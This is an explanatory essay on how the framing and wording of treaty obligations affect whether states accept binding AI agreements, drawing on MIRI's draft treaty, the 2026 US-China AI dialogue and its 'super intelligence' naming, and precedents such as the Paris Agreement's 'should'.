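# How framing affects whether states accept binding obligations in AI agreements

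## What are states asked to accept, and what is framing?

In an international AI agreement, governments make commitments about the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most such commitments have been voluntary. At a 2023 summit in the United Kingdom, more than twenty countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks of advanced AI and called for cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) identifies the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights as the first legally binding treaty in the field, but the convention does not limit how powerful an AI system may be. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted stricter treaties that would require governments to limit AI development, tell each other about it, and let others check that they comply.

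Framing is how an obligation is worded and presented, as distinct from what it requires. A treaty can call a limit on AI training a pause, a cap or a safety threshold. It can present a requirement to report to a rival as a burden on the sender or a right of the receiver. It is hard to establish whether such choices change a government's decision, because negotiators who change the wording usually change the obligation too.

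### Pause, disclosure and verification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns against building superhuman AI, has published an unusually detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and includes an example of each kind of duty.

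A pause obligation is a duty to stop, slow or cap some AI development. Article IV of the draft has each party ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic used to train a model. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits would restrict developers immediately, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed the higher figure by mid-2025. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had earlier set out the same type of duty, called the "Moratorium Threshold". Scholefield and colleagues prefer a conditional version, in which development above a threshold may go ahead unless public AI safety institutes find the risk unacceptable.

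A disclosure obligation is a duty to tell other states about AI systems, tests, training runs or incidents. In the MIRI draft, a party must report any training run above 10²² FLOP to a new international technical body before the run begins, and include the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The rule therefore requires permission as well as reporting, and a government that accepted it as mere "notification" would have misread it. An appendix to the draft sketches a much lighter arrangement for an earlier stage, in which the two countries notify each other of major runs and exchange confidential yearly disclosures that leave out model weights and algorithms. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise suggests that rivals begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres and updates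 on their internal AI capabilities.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Articles V and VII of the draft require continuous on-site monitoring of every cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, and rerunning a declared workload to check that the results match. Article X adds challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host must open the site within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, which gives those two a veto that no other party has.

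Other proposals include largely the same measures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that many policies recur.

### What makes an obligation binding

A binding obligation is one that a state accepts as law, usually by treaty, so breaching it is unlawful. The injured state can make a legal claim and seek a remedy, but it seldom has a court or police force to enforce one. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal commitment into three dimensions, each of which can range from weak to strong independently of the others.

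*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule binds the state under international law. *Precision* is the degree to which the rule specifies the conduct it requires. *Delegation* is the degree to which third parties, such as courts or international agencies, have authority to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. Abbott and colleagues rated the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, because the two governments judged compliance themselves. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a set of East–West undertakings on security and human rights, was fairly precise but expressly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague.

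The MIRI draft imposes strong obligations, and its numerical thresholds make most of them precise, though its general ban on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence is much looser. The degree of delegation varies by state. The head of the technical body could tighten the training limit immediately, and the change would stand for thirty days without anyone's approval. After that, either the United States or China could veto it, but the other parties would have no veto.

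Abbott and colleagues also separate legal form from content, so a declaration without legal force can contain exactly the same commitments as a treaty. They add that whether a text is binding depends on the parties' intent, which lawyers infer from the whole document, its form and its negotiating history rather than from any single verb or title.

### From talks to compliance

Governments make a treaty in stages, and they can stop at any of them. They first agree to talk. If the talks produce a text, representatives sign it. For major security treaties, signature alone does not usually bind the state. The government must then ratify the treaty, which means formally declaring its consent after getting any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that is a two-thirds vote of the Senate. The treaty enters into force once the required parties have ratified it, and compliance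 becomes an issue only then. Strictly speaking, acceptance covers signature and ratification, but not the earlier agreement to talk or later compliance.

In arms control, states have completed some of these stages but not others. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how START II, a follow-up to the first treaty cutting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, never entered into force. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but kept developing biological weapons in secret. Russia halted on-site inspections under New START, a later nuclear treaty, in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, yet both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

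A phrase that persuades a delegation to negotiate may therefore have little effect on a legislature that has to vote on the resulting burdens. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft describes a path to adoption that starts with a joint pledge against certain uses of AI, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of training runs, and ends with negotiated limits. A government that accepted the opening pledge would have taken on a much lighter duty than the final limits would impose, even if the two documents used similar language.

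### Why governments refuse

Four reasons for refusal recur in this literature, and drafters largely concede them.

- **Fear of falling behind.** MIRI acknowledges that AI brings real benefits and that states do not want to trail their rivals. Scher and colleagues reckoned in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also admit that their agreement gives up the American lead.
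- **Loss of sovereignty.** Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that governments will want a plausible way out, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Handing the decision to lift a limit to a panel of experts would, in Finke's view, make them less likely to join.
- **Exposure of secrets.** The United States turned down a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention over concerns about proprietary information, as Wasil and colleagues note. AI inspectors would be looking at training data and code.
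- **Domestic opposition.** A cap on training imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and the people who bear them can lobby against ratification.

Most of these are objections to what a treaty would do. Better wording cannot make a lead over a rival less valuable or a trade secret less exposed. It can help more when a government objects partly to how a concession looks, which is most likely when the objection is about sovereignty.

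### Rewording a duty and changing it

Negotiators and commentators use "framing" loosely, and the word can cover three quite different operations.

One way to frame an obligation is to put the same duty in different words. MIRI's draft has two published versions. In the report, each party "creates or empowers" a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research, while the wording in *Article IX*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, is "shall create or empower". The site also calls the document a treaty, while the report calls it an agreement. If both texts are meant to bind, these differences don't change what a government must do.

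Another kind of framing keeps the duty the same but stresses a different aspect of it. On-site monitoring of chips puts foreign inspectors and cameras in a country's data centres, but it is also the condition for the country to keep using those chips, and Scher and colleagues present it as a positive incentive to join. Psychologists study a closely related effect called gain and loss framing. A duty can also be presented as serving a different purpose. Scher and colleagues want a halt chiefly because they fear losing control of superhuman AI, but they point out that it would also help against mass unemployment and misuse, so a government that doesn't share their main worry might support the same cap.

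The third operation is to change the duty and present the change as one of wording. The draft's withdrawal clause shows how easily this can happen. Abbott and colleagues observe that most arms control agreements repeat a formula from the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which lets a party leave, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The right to leave is substance, because in many cases a treaty with no withdrawal clause gives no such right under the articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that Finke quotes. The reference to sovereignty is framing, and a drafter could delete it without narrowing the right.

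The MIRI draft keeps the standard exit clause nearly word for word, but it also requires a departing state to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during the twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues say they found no ready precedent for measures that go this far. A minister could truthfully tell a parliament that the treaty contains the standard exit clause, even though leaving would be far harder than under the test ban treaty.

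The two versions of the draft also differ here. *Article XV* from If Anyone Builds It requires a departing state to cooperate with the treaty's international agency. The report requires it to cooperate with the technical body and with members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China. This makes the obligation different for any third country, which would have to cooperate with other governments as well as a treaty body.

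Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating advance notice of large training runs. A proposes, "Each Party shall notify the other before a training run above the threshold." B dislikes this wording and offers instead, "Each Party is entitled to notice before such a run." In a binding treaty about each other's runs, both sentences require A to tell B about A's runs and B to tell A about B's. The second does so because a right to notice means nothing unless the other state has a duty to give it. The sentences differ only in whether they open with what a government must give or what it will get.

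Other edits of similar size do not preserve the duty.

| Wording | What it requires | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "Each Party shall notify the other before a training run above the threshold." | Notice before every such run | Starting point |
| "Each Party is entitled to notice before such a run." | The same, between two parties | Words only |
| "Each Party should notify the other…" | Nothing strictly; notice is encouraged | Weaker obligation |
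| "Each Party may notify the other…" | Nothing; notice is permitted | No obligation |
| "Each Party shall notify the other of significant training runs." | Notice of runs that the notifying party considers significant | Less precision |
| "Each Party shall notify the other within 30 days of starting…" | Notice after the run has begun | Different duty |

If an agreement says that governments "shall" report a training run, a government that stays silent has broken the law. If it says "should", the silence only disappoints the other party, because Abbott and colleagues class such language as hortatory, creating weak legal obligations at best. The meaning of "should" also depends on context. Scholefield and colleagues write that states "should" ensure a pause after an adverse finding, but they are recommending what a mandatory treaty ought to contain.

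"Shall notify" and "is entitled to notice" can also stop being equivalent if a third state joins, because "entitled to notice" leaves open who owes the notice and whether it goes to every party or to a central office. A lawyer would want both points settled before agreeing that only the wording had changed.

This makes it hard to tell whether framing changed a state's decision. If one of the two governments rejects "shall notify" in the spring and signs a text with "should notify" in the autumn, the softer tone may have helped, but the simpler explanation is that it agreed to less. Even if it signs the "entitled" version, with its duties intact, the threshold may have risen over the summer, the other side may have offered something in return, or an accident may have frightened both governments. Abbott and colleagues met a similar difficulty with legal form, because states keep rules for many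 reasons, including reciprocity and reputation, and it is hard to isolate what the law itself contributes. They infer that governments believe the form of an agreement makes a difference, because governments take care over it, but that belief doesn't show that form has an effect.

Comparing finished treaties does not isolate the effect of wording, because governments choose the wording to suit the commitment. They often use softer forms where norms are contested and they want to protect their autonomy, so soft texts and reluctant signatories tend to occur together. In the ozone agreements, wording and content changed at the same time. The 1985 convention used general language, and within two years the Montreal Protocol set exact, elaborate rules and demanded more of states. Isolating the effect of wording would require presenting the same duty to comparable decision-makers at the same time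 in two versions. That almost never happens in diplomacy, but researchers can at least compare successive drafts to see what else changed when the wording did.

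## What did wording change in the 2026 US-China talks on AI?

On 26 September 2026 the United States and China announced a government dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Two weeks earlier the head of an American AI company had called for slower AI development, and both governments had dismissed the idea. The September agreement demanded far less than a slowdown and came out of talks between governments, so its mild language may not be why it succeeded where the more alarming call had failed. Washington and Beijing each published an account of what they had agreed, so readers can check at least some of these explanations against the texts.

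### The talks of 2024

The two countries held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes their failure to mismatched expectations. The American side sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In the Chinese account, a China Radio report published in Bulgarian by 24 Chasa as *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, the exchange was professional and constructive, and China was willing to work towards global standards but objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The broad label "AI dialogue" had probably helped both governments agree to meet without settling what they would discuss.

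One way to join the two agendas was "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Singer notes that the idea failed in 2024 and thinks it should fail again.

That November, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the commitment in its account of the meeting. It was a political statement with no verification, and it required little change in US policy because the Pentagon had already adopted much the same rule in its 2022 nuclear policy.

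### From the Beijing summit to the calls for a slowdown

After Geneva the two governments held no official AI talks for two years. In May 2026 President Donald Trump went to Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to restart them. Announcing the decision, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance (Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). This general wording tied neither side to an agenda.

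The United States did adopt one Chinese phrase at the Beijing summit. Xi had a new description of the relationship, "constructive strategic stability", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit used a version of it, with "fairness and reciprocity" as its basis. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the Trump administration was adopting Xi's framing. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase, since Washington was promoting deals and Beijing was promoting a doctrine. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The phrase was easy to adopt because it described the relationship without requiring either government to do anything.

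Suspicion of the talks grew over the summer. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race. On 3 September, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticised both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while it expanded sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing kept asking for substantive technical talks but had published no agenda, so the United States was shaping most of it. Xiao suggested starting small, with designated emergency contact points for AI in the relevant agencies of each government.

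Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for something larger in an open letter published on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. "Pace" is a gentler verb than "pause" because it implies that development continues. The request was also milder than a treaty like MIRI's, which would stop large training runs outright, because having tools to control speed does not commit anyone to a particular speed.

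Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on 12 September, calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they were making their models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). But Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead over China, so from the Chinese side this was a proposal to slow down and stay behind. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reported that Beijing was responding both to the proposed slowdown and to demands for tighter curbs on Chinese model makers.

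Guo answered two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, quoted by Mint, was blunter. It accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, and called the plan a "silent AI Cold War". Beijing's complaint was mainly about whom the plan would benefit. The editorial did not deny the danger, and argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Around the same time, China's cyberspace regulator warned of the same risk in an updated safety framework.

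Trump also rejected the warnings, on different grounds. In a call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" and said the critics were playing into the hands of people who might include China. Chinese state media, by contrast, described the slowdown as an American scheme against China. Both responses fit reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, but they could also reflect each government's strong interest in building AI quickly.

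However, Amodei had addressed companies and had not presented a treaty to either government. Guo and Trump were commenting on an idea, and neither had rejected a binding obligation.

### What the two governments agreed in September

Officials were already working on something more modest. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during trade consultations in the United States. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on an incident channel at the meetings, which took place the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington and less than a week after the "fear-mongering" statement.

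After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of outcomes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list's sentences on AI, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
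|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
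| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not on the list |
| Basis of the relationship | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" | "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" |

Apart from the name, the passages on AI are so similar that the two governments almost certainly worked from a shared draft. The other differences are minor. One text says "by November" and the other "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the first. "Established" sounds more finished than "agree on the establishment", but the second phrase comes from an official English version of a Chinese text and may not be deliberate.

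Neither government promised much. Nothing in either text requires a government to use the incident channel, even though it sounds like a disclosure obligation. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify a message or what notice each side would give the other. On Abbott and colleagues' scales for legal commitments, the channel would score low on precision and have no delegation, and neither government presented it as legally binding. It is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that reduces suspicion without limiting what anyone can build.

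On the day the lists appeared, Trump ruled out both a slowdown and any extensive sharing. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that America was ahead by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". By contrast, Xi had said at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit* reports.

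The line about respect, fairness and reciprocity was the same in both languages, but the two sides' meanings differed just as much. The White House had mentioned only fairness and reciprocity in May, and had added respect by September. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, then defined the three words for Chinese journalists, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*. He said respect covers each side's territorial integrity, social system and core interests, fairness rules out pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages", and reciprocity means equal sovereignty with no hierarchy. Within a day or so of his own government publishing the word "fairness", Trump promised to keep a long lead in AI, which would be unfair by Wang's definition.

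The American title also differed from the American text. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit refers to advancing a "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China" and omits respect. In American trade politics, "reciprocal" usually means that China should lower its barriers to match American ones. Trump could show the title to voters, while Wang could show the full phrase to a Chinese audience.

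### One technology, two names

The name of the technology is the only case in which the wording clearly differed while the commitment stayed the same. Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI. He told reporters that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. After meeting Xi, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and the White House listed agreement on it among the results of the summit.

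Beijing responded cautiously. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China attached importance to the American position and respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson did not say that China would use the term. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that the ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's reaction. Two days later Guo still referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence".

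Separate texts let China avoid contradicting Trump without adopting his vocabulary. If China had insisted on "AI" in the American text, or Washington had insisted on "SI" in the Chinese one, the two sides might have spent the summit arguing over the term. This approach would be harder to use in a single treaty, although treaties often have equally valid versions in two languages.

The new name may make future agreements ambiguous. Researchers and campaigners generally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, which MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent. The Trump administration now uses almost the same word for the AI products people already use. Both senses appear in one article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, in which Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good" and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants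 to ban "artificial superintelligence". An agreement limiting "SI" would need to define the term before anyone could tell whether it covered every chatbot or no existing system.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent spoke about the dialogue in New York on 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that his speech kept cooperation separate from rivalry. Bessent said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, but the talks could "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also described the incident channel as a way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. A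 duty to send these alerts would be a larger commitment than the channel in the September texts, but describing the channel this way in a speech doesn't create that duty.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Xiao had advised governments not to impose new restrictions on technology just before a dialogue. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November and gave Trump an unusually warm welcome.

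Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He had used nearly the same words at a Shanghai AI conference in July. That wording doesn't mention weapons. Bessent introduced the military reference the day after Xi's remarks to Trump, when he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

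There is no text to read, so what was agreed depends on which of Bessent's sentences one chooses. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes several from the same interview. In one, he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which seems to include choosing a single target or rerouting a supply convoy. In another, he said SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which covers only the start of large operations. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since it applies even to an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

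Both armed forces have reasons to leave this vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He worried that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure would come to rely on AI recommendations. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) mentions that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but is much less definite.

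Trump's wording changed during the trip. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. By 20 November he was telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails", and he told a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. This may be an example of framing, in which he rejected regulation under one name and welcomed it under another within days. He may also have been choosing between two kinds of agreement. Guo had said in September that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which "globalist" could describe, while an arrangement between two leaders gives the UN no role. We can't tell which explanation is right from Trump's statements, because he did not specify any rules.

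Both governments had announced another exchange for November. The Korea Times took this to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, and it is unclear whether officials also held a separate round. As of 5 December, Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

### Wording, content or proposer?

Comparing Amodei's call with the September agreement cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the two differed in other ways too. Amodei, the head of a company, spoke of danger and slowing down, asked for a real sacrifice, and paired the request with an American lead over China. The September agreement was between governments, was framed as dialogue, required almost nothing, and did not say which country should lead. Any one of these differences, or all of them together, could explain the different reception.

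The two names allow a cleaner comparison, because the dialogue and the channel were the same under both. China accepted both the dialogue and the channel while declining to adopt "super intelligence", and the United States accepted them while China kept saying "AI", so the two governments did not need a common name. This does not show that names have no effect, because each government used the name it preferred and neither had to sign a text containing the other's, which is where resistance would have shown up. Trump might also have been less willing to discuss the risks of something called "artificial intelligence", but the summit did not test this.

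Whether a proposal came from a government probably affected the tone of the replies, since the Global Times editorial attacked Amodei's supposed motives. But government proposals can fail too. The official Geneva talks led nowhere because each side wanted something the other would not give. Xiao's proposal for contact points, like Amodei's for a slowdown, came from outside government, yet it resembled what the two sides agreed three weeks later. That fits the view that a small enough request can succeed whoever makes it, although Xiao works at a leading Chinese university and is hardly comparable to the head of an American AI company. A fairer test would need a Chinese official to propose Amodei's slowdown, or Amodei to propose only a hotline.

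The size of each demand explains the most about what the two governments accepted and refused in 2026, with the fewest assumptions. None of the items they accepted limited the training of AI models or obliged either side to disclose anything specific. Trump said that because the United States was ahead, he would not slow down or open up. When an interviewer asked Bessent how the military understanding fitted with winning the AI race, he said it had nothing to do with competition. These reasons match what the governments accepted and refused, although politicians' stated reasons are partly salesmanship. This evidence is limited because the mild items also had mild names, so the record contains no demanding obligation presented in friendly words.

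The summits also covered issues other than AI. In September the two sides agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and extended their trade truce by two months. By November Xi had another reason to be agreeable. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, one economist argues that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further chip controls. A leader in that position might accept a dialogue under almost any name, and we can't tell from the published texts how much of the package's appeal came from the AI items.

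Wording seems to have helped most with how each government presented the talks. Trump could announce "guardrails" while promising his supporters that there would be no brakes, and Beijing could report a relationship of equals without mentioning "super intelligence" in its own list. Leaving "incident" undefined probably also made the September agreement quicker to reach, but it postponed the hardest part, which is deciding which events each side must report. If negotiators later list those events and keep the friendly names "dialogue" and "channel", they will be asking more of each state under the same names. A refusal then would be much better evidence about how content affects acceptance than anything the two governments did in 2026.

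## What do soft or ambiguous legal words gain and cost?

Drafters have many ways to make a text easier to sign, such as leaving a term undefined, as the United States and China did with "incident" in September 2026. Some weaken a duty so that it openly requires less. Others make it ambiguous, so that governments can sign while disagreeing about what it requires.

### How a drafter softens a duty

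The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is binding but contains most of the usual softening devices. Article 3 does not require parties to apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes national defence altogether. Public authorities must follow the convention's rules, but each government can choose whether to apply the same rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A government could therefore ratify the convention without ever applying its specific rules to the companies that build the most powerful AI.

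Under Article 16 of the convention, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The word "shall" makes the duty binding, but a government can fulfil it by considering a ban and deciding against one.

Phrases such as "as appropriate" let the party that has a duty decide what the duty requires. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to collaborate "as appropriate" and recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. Each government decides what is appropriate for it, so others will struggle to show that it has fallen short. Undefined terms have much the same effect.

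Drafters can also postpone the more demanding limits by starting with a framework convention, in which states agree only on general aims and institutions. The limits go into later protocols that each state may join or refuse. In the ozone agreements, states adopted strict limits within two years of the framework. In climate diplomacy, however, the US Senate approved the 1992 UN convention but never voted on the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which added binding emission cuts for developed countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol and never sent it to the Senate. Other governments could infer little from American acceptance of the framework about whether the United States would accept the limits.

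### One word in the Paris Agreement

On 12 December 2015 the French hosts of the Paris climate conference circulated an intended final text. Under its Article 4.4, developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" keep increasing their efforts. The American delegation had expected "should" in both places, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French that the United States could not join with "shall" in the text. According to Kerry, as quoted in Balkinization (2015), an American blog on constitutional law, the drafters realised somebody had made a mistake and accepted responsibility. An official then read out the change to "should" in a list of small corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement without debate.

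The word mattered because the Obama administration wanted an agreement that the president could join on executive authority alone. Werksman, writing in the Maryland Journal of International Law, explains that the administration took this approach because it did not expect a Republican-controlled Senate to consent to a new climate treaty. Obama's lawyers could argue that existing American law and the 1992 convention already covered the other duties in the text, but they could not easily have argued this about a new, legally binding duty to have an emissions target.

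Using "shall" instead of "should" would hardly have changed American climate plans at the time, because the administration had already announced its own economy-wide target. But it would have changed who had to consent to the agreement. "Should" left the decision to a president who wanted the agreement, while just over a third of the Senate could probably have blocked a version with "shall".

This changed the obligation, even though the conference handled it as a correction. Bodansky (2016) separates the legal form of the whole agreement from the legal character of each provision. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but a treaty can contain provisions that create no legal duty, and Article 4.4 became one of them. Rajamani (2016), in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the result as a mix of hard, soft and non-obligations with blurred boundaries. The hard obligations include preparing and submitting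 a national target and reporting on emissions, but no country has a legal duty to reach its target. An AI agreement on the same pattern would make reporting large training runs a legal duty and let each government choose its own cap.

The concession had drawbacks in the United States. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, noted that some members questioned whether the president could or should join without the Senate's consent. Later presidents, also acting without the Senate, left the agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Senate consent might not have prevented this, since George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 although the Senate had approved it thirty years earlier. But a two-thirds vote would have required support from both parties, which might have made leaving politically harder.

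No one knows whether "should" also made governments less likely to cut emissions. Bodansky, quoted in Balkinization, thinks the question is almost impossible to answer empirically.

### Ambiguity that both sides want

"Should" is weak, but its meaning is fairly clear. Constructive ambiguity, by contrast, is deliberately unclear wording that lets each side read a text in its own favour. The best-known example is United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously in November 1967, five months after Israel captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "the" or "all" before "territories".

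Israel took the phrase "from territories occupied" in UN Security Council Resolution 242 to mean that it could keep some of the land and settle its borders by negotiation, while Arab governments took it to mean withdrawal from all of the land. Arab governments could point to the preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war, and to the French version, where "des territoires occupés" most naturally means "from *the* occupied territories". Britain, which drafted the resolution, had deliberately left the wording open, declining to add "all" when the Soviet Union pressed for it.

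The vague wording helped Egypt, Jordan and Israel all accept the resolution. Egypt and Israel later built their 1979 peace treaty on it, under which Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula. But governments still dispute what the resolution requires in the West Bank. The drafters don't deserve all the blame for this, because a clear text in either direction would probably have failed in 1967, leaving no resolution.

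An AI agreement would have less room for this kind of ambiguity. Resolution 242 set out principles for a later settlement, so the parties could postpone arguing over what it meant, but a cap on training runs has to work from its first day. If the parties disagree about which runs count, one may start a run that the other considers a breach, and the argument over wording will become an accusation of cheating.

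In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty. The condition about intent suited the United States, which wanted to stop commercial theft without giving up its own spying for national security.

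That condition also made a breach very hard to prove. Suppose Chinese hackers copy the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. This breaks the pledge if the aim is to help a state-owned aircraft company, but not if it is to help the air force. An investigator can often trace the theft, but it is harder to show what officials intended, because both the company and the air force could use the same file.

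The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Chinese military reforms and American pressure. By late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. Beijing denied stealing commercial secrets. The agreement's inexact text gave the two governments no shared test for settling the dispute, though relations had worsened badly by then and an exact text might have failed too.

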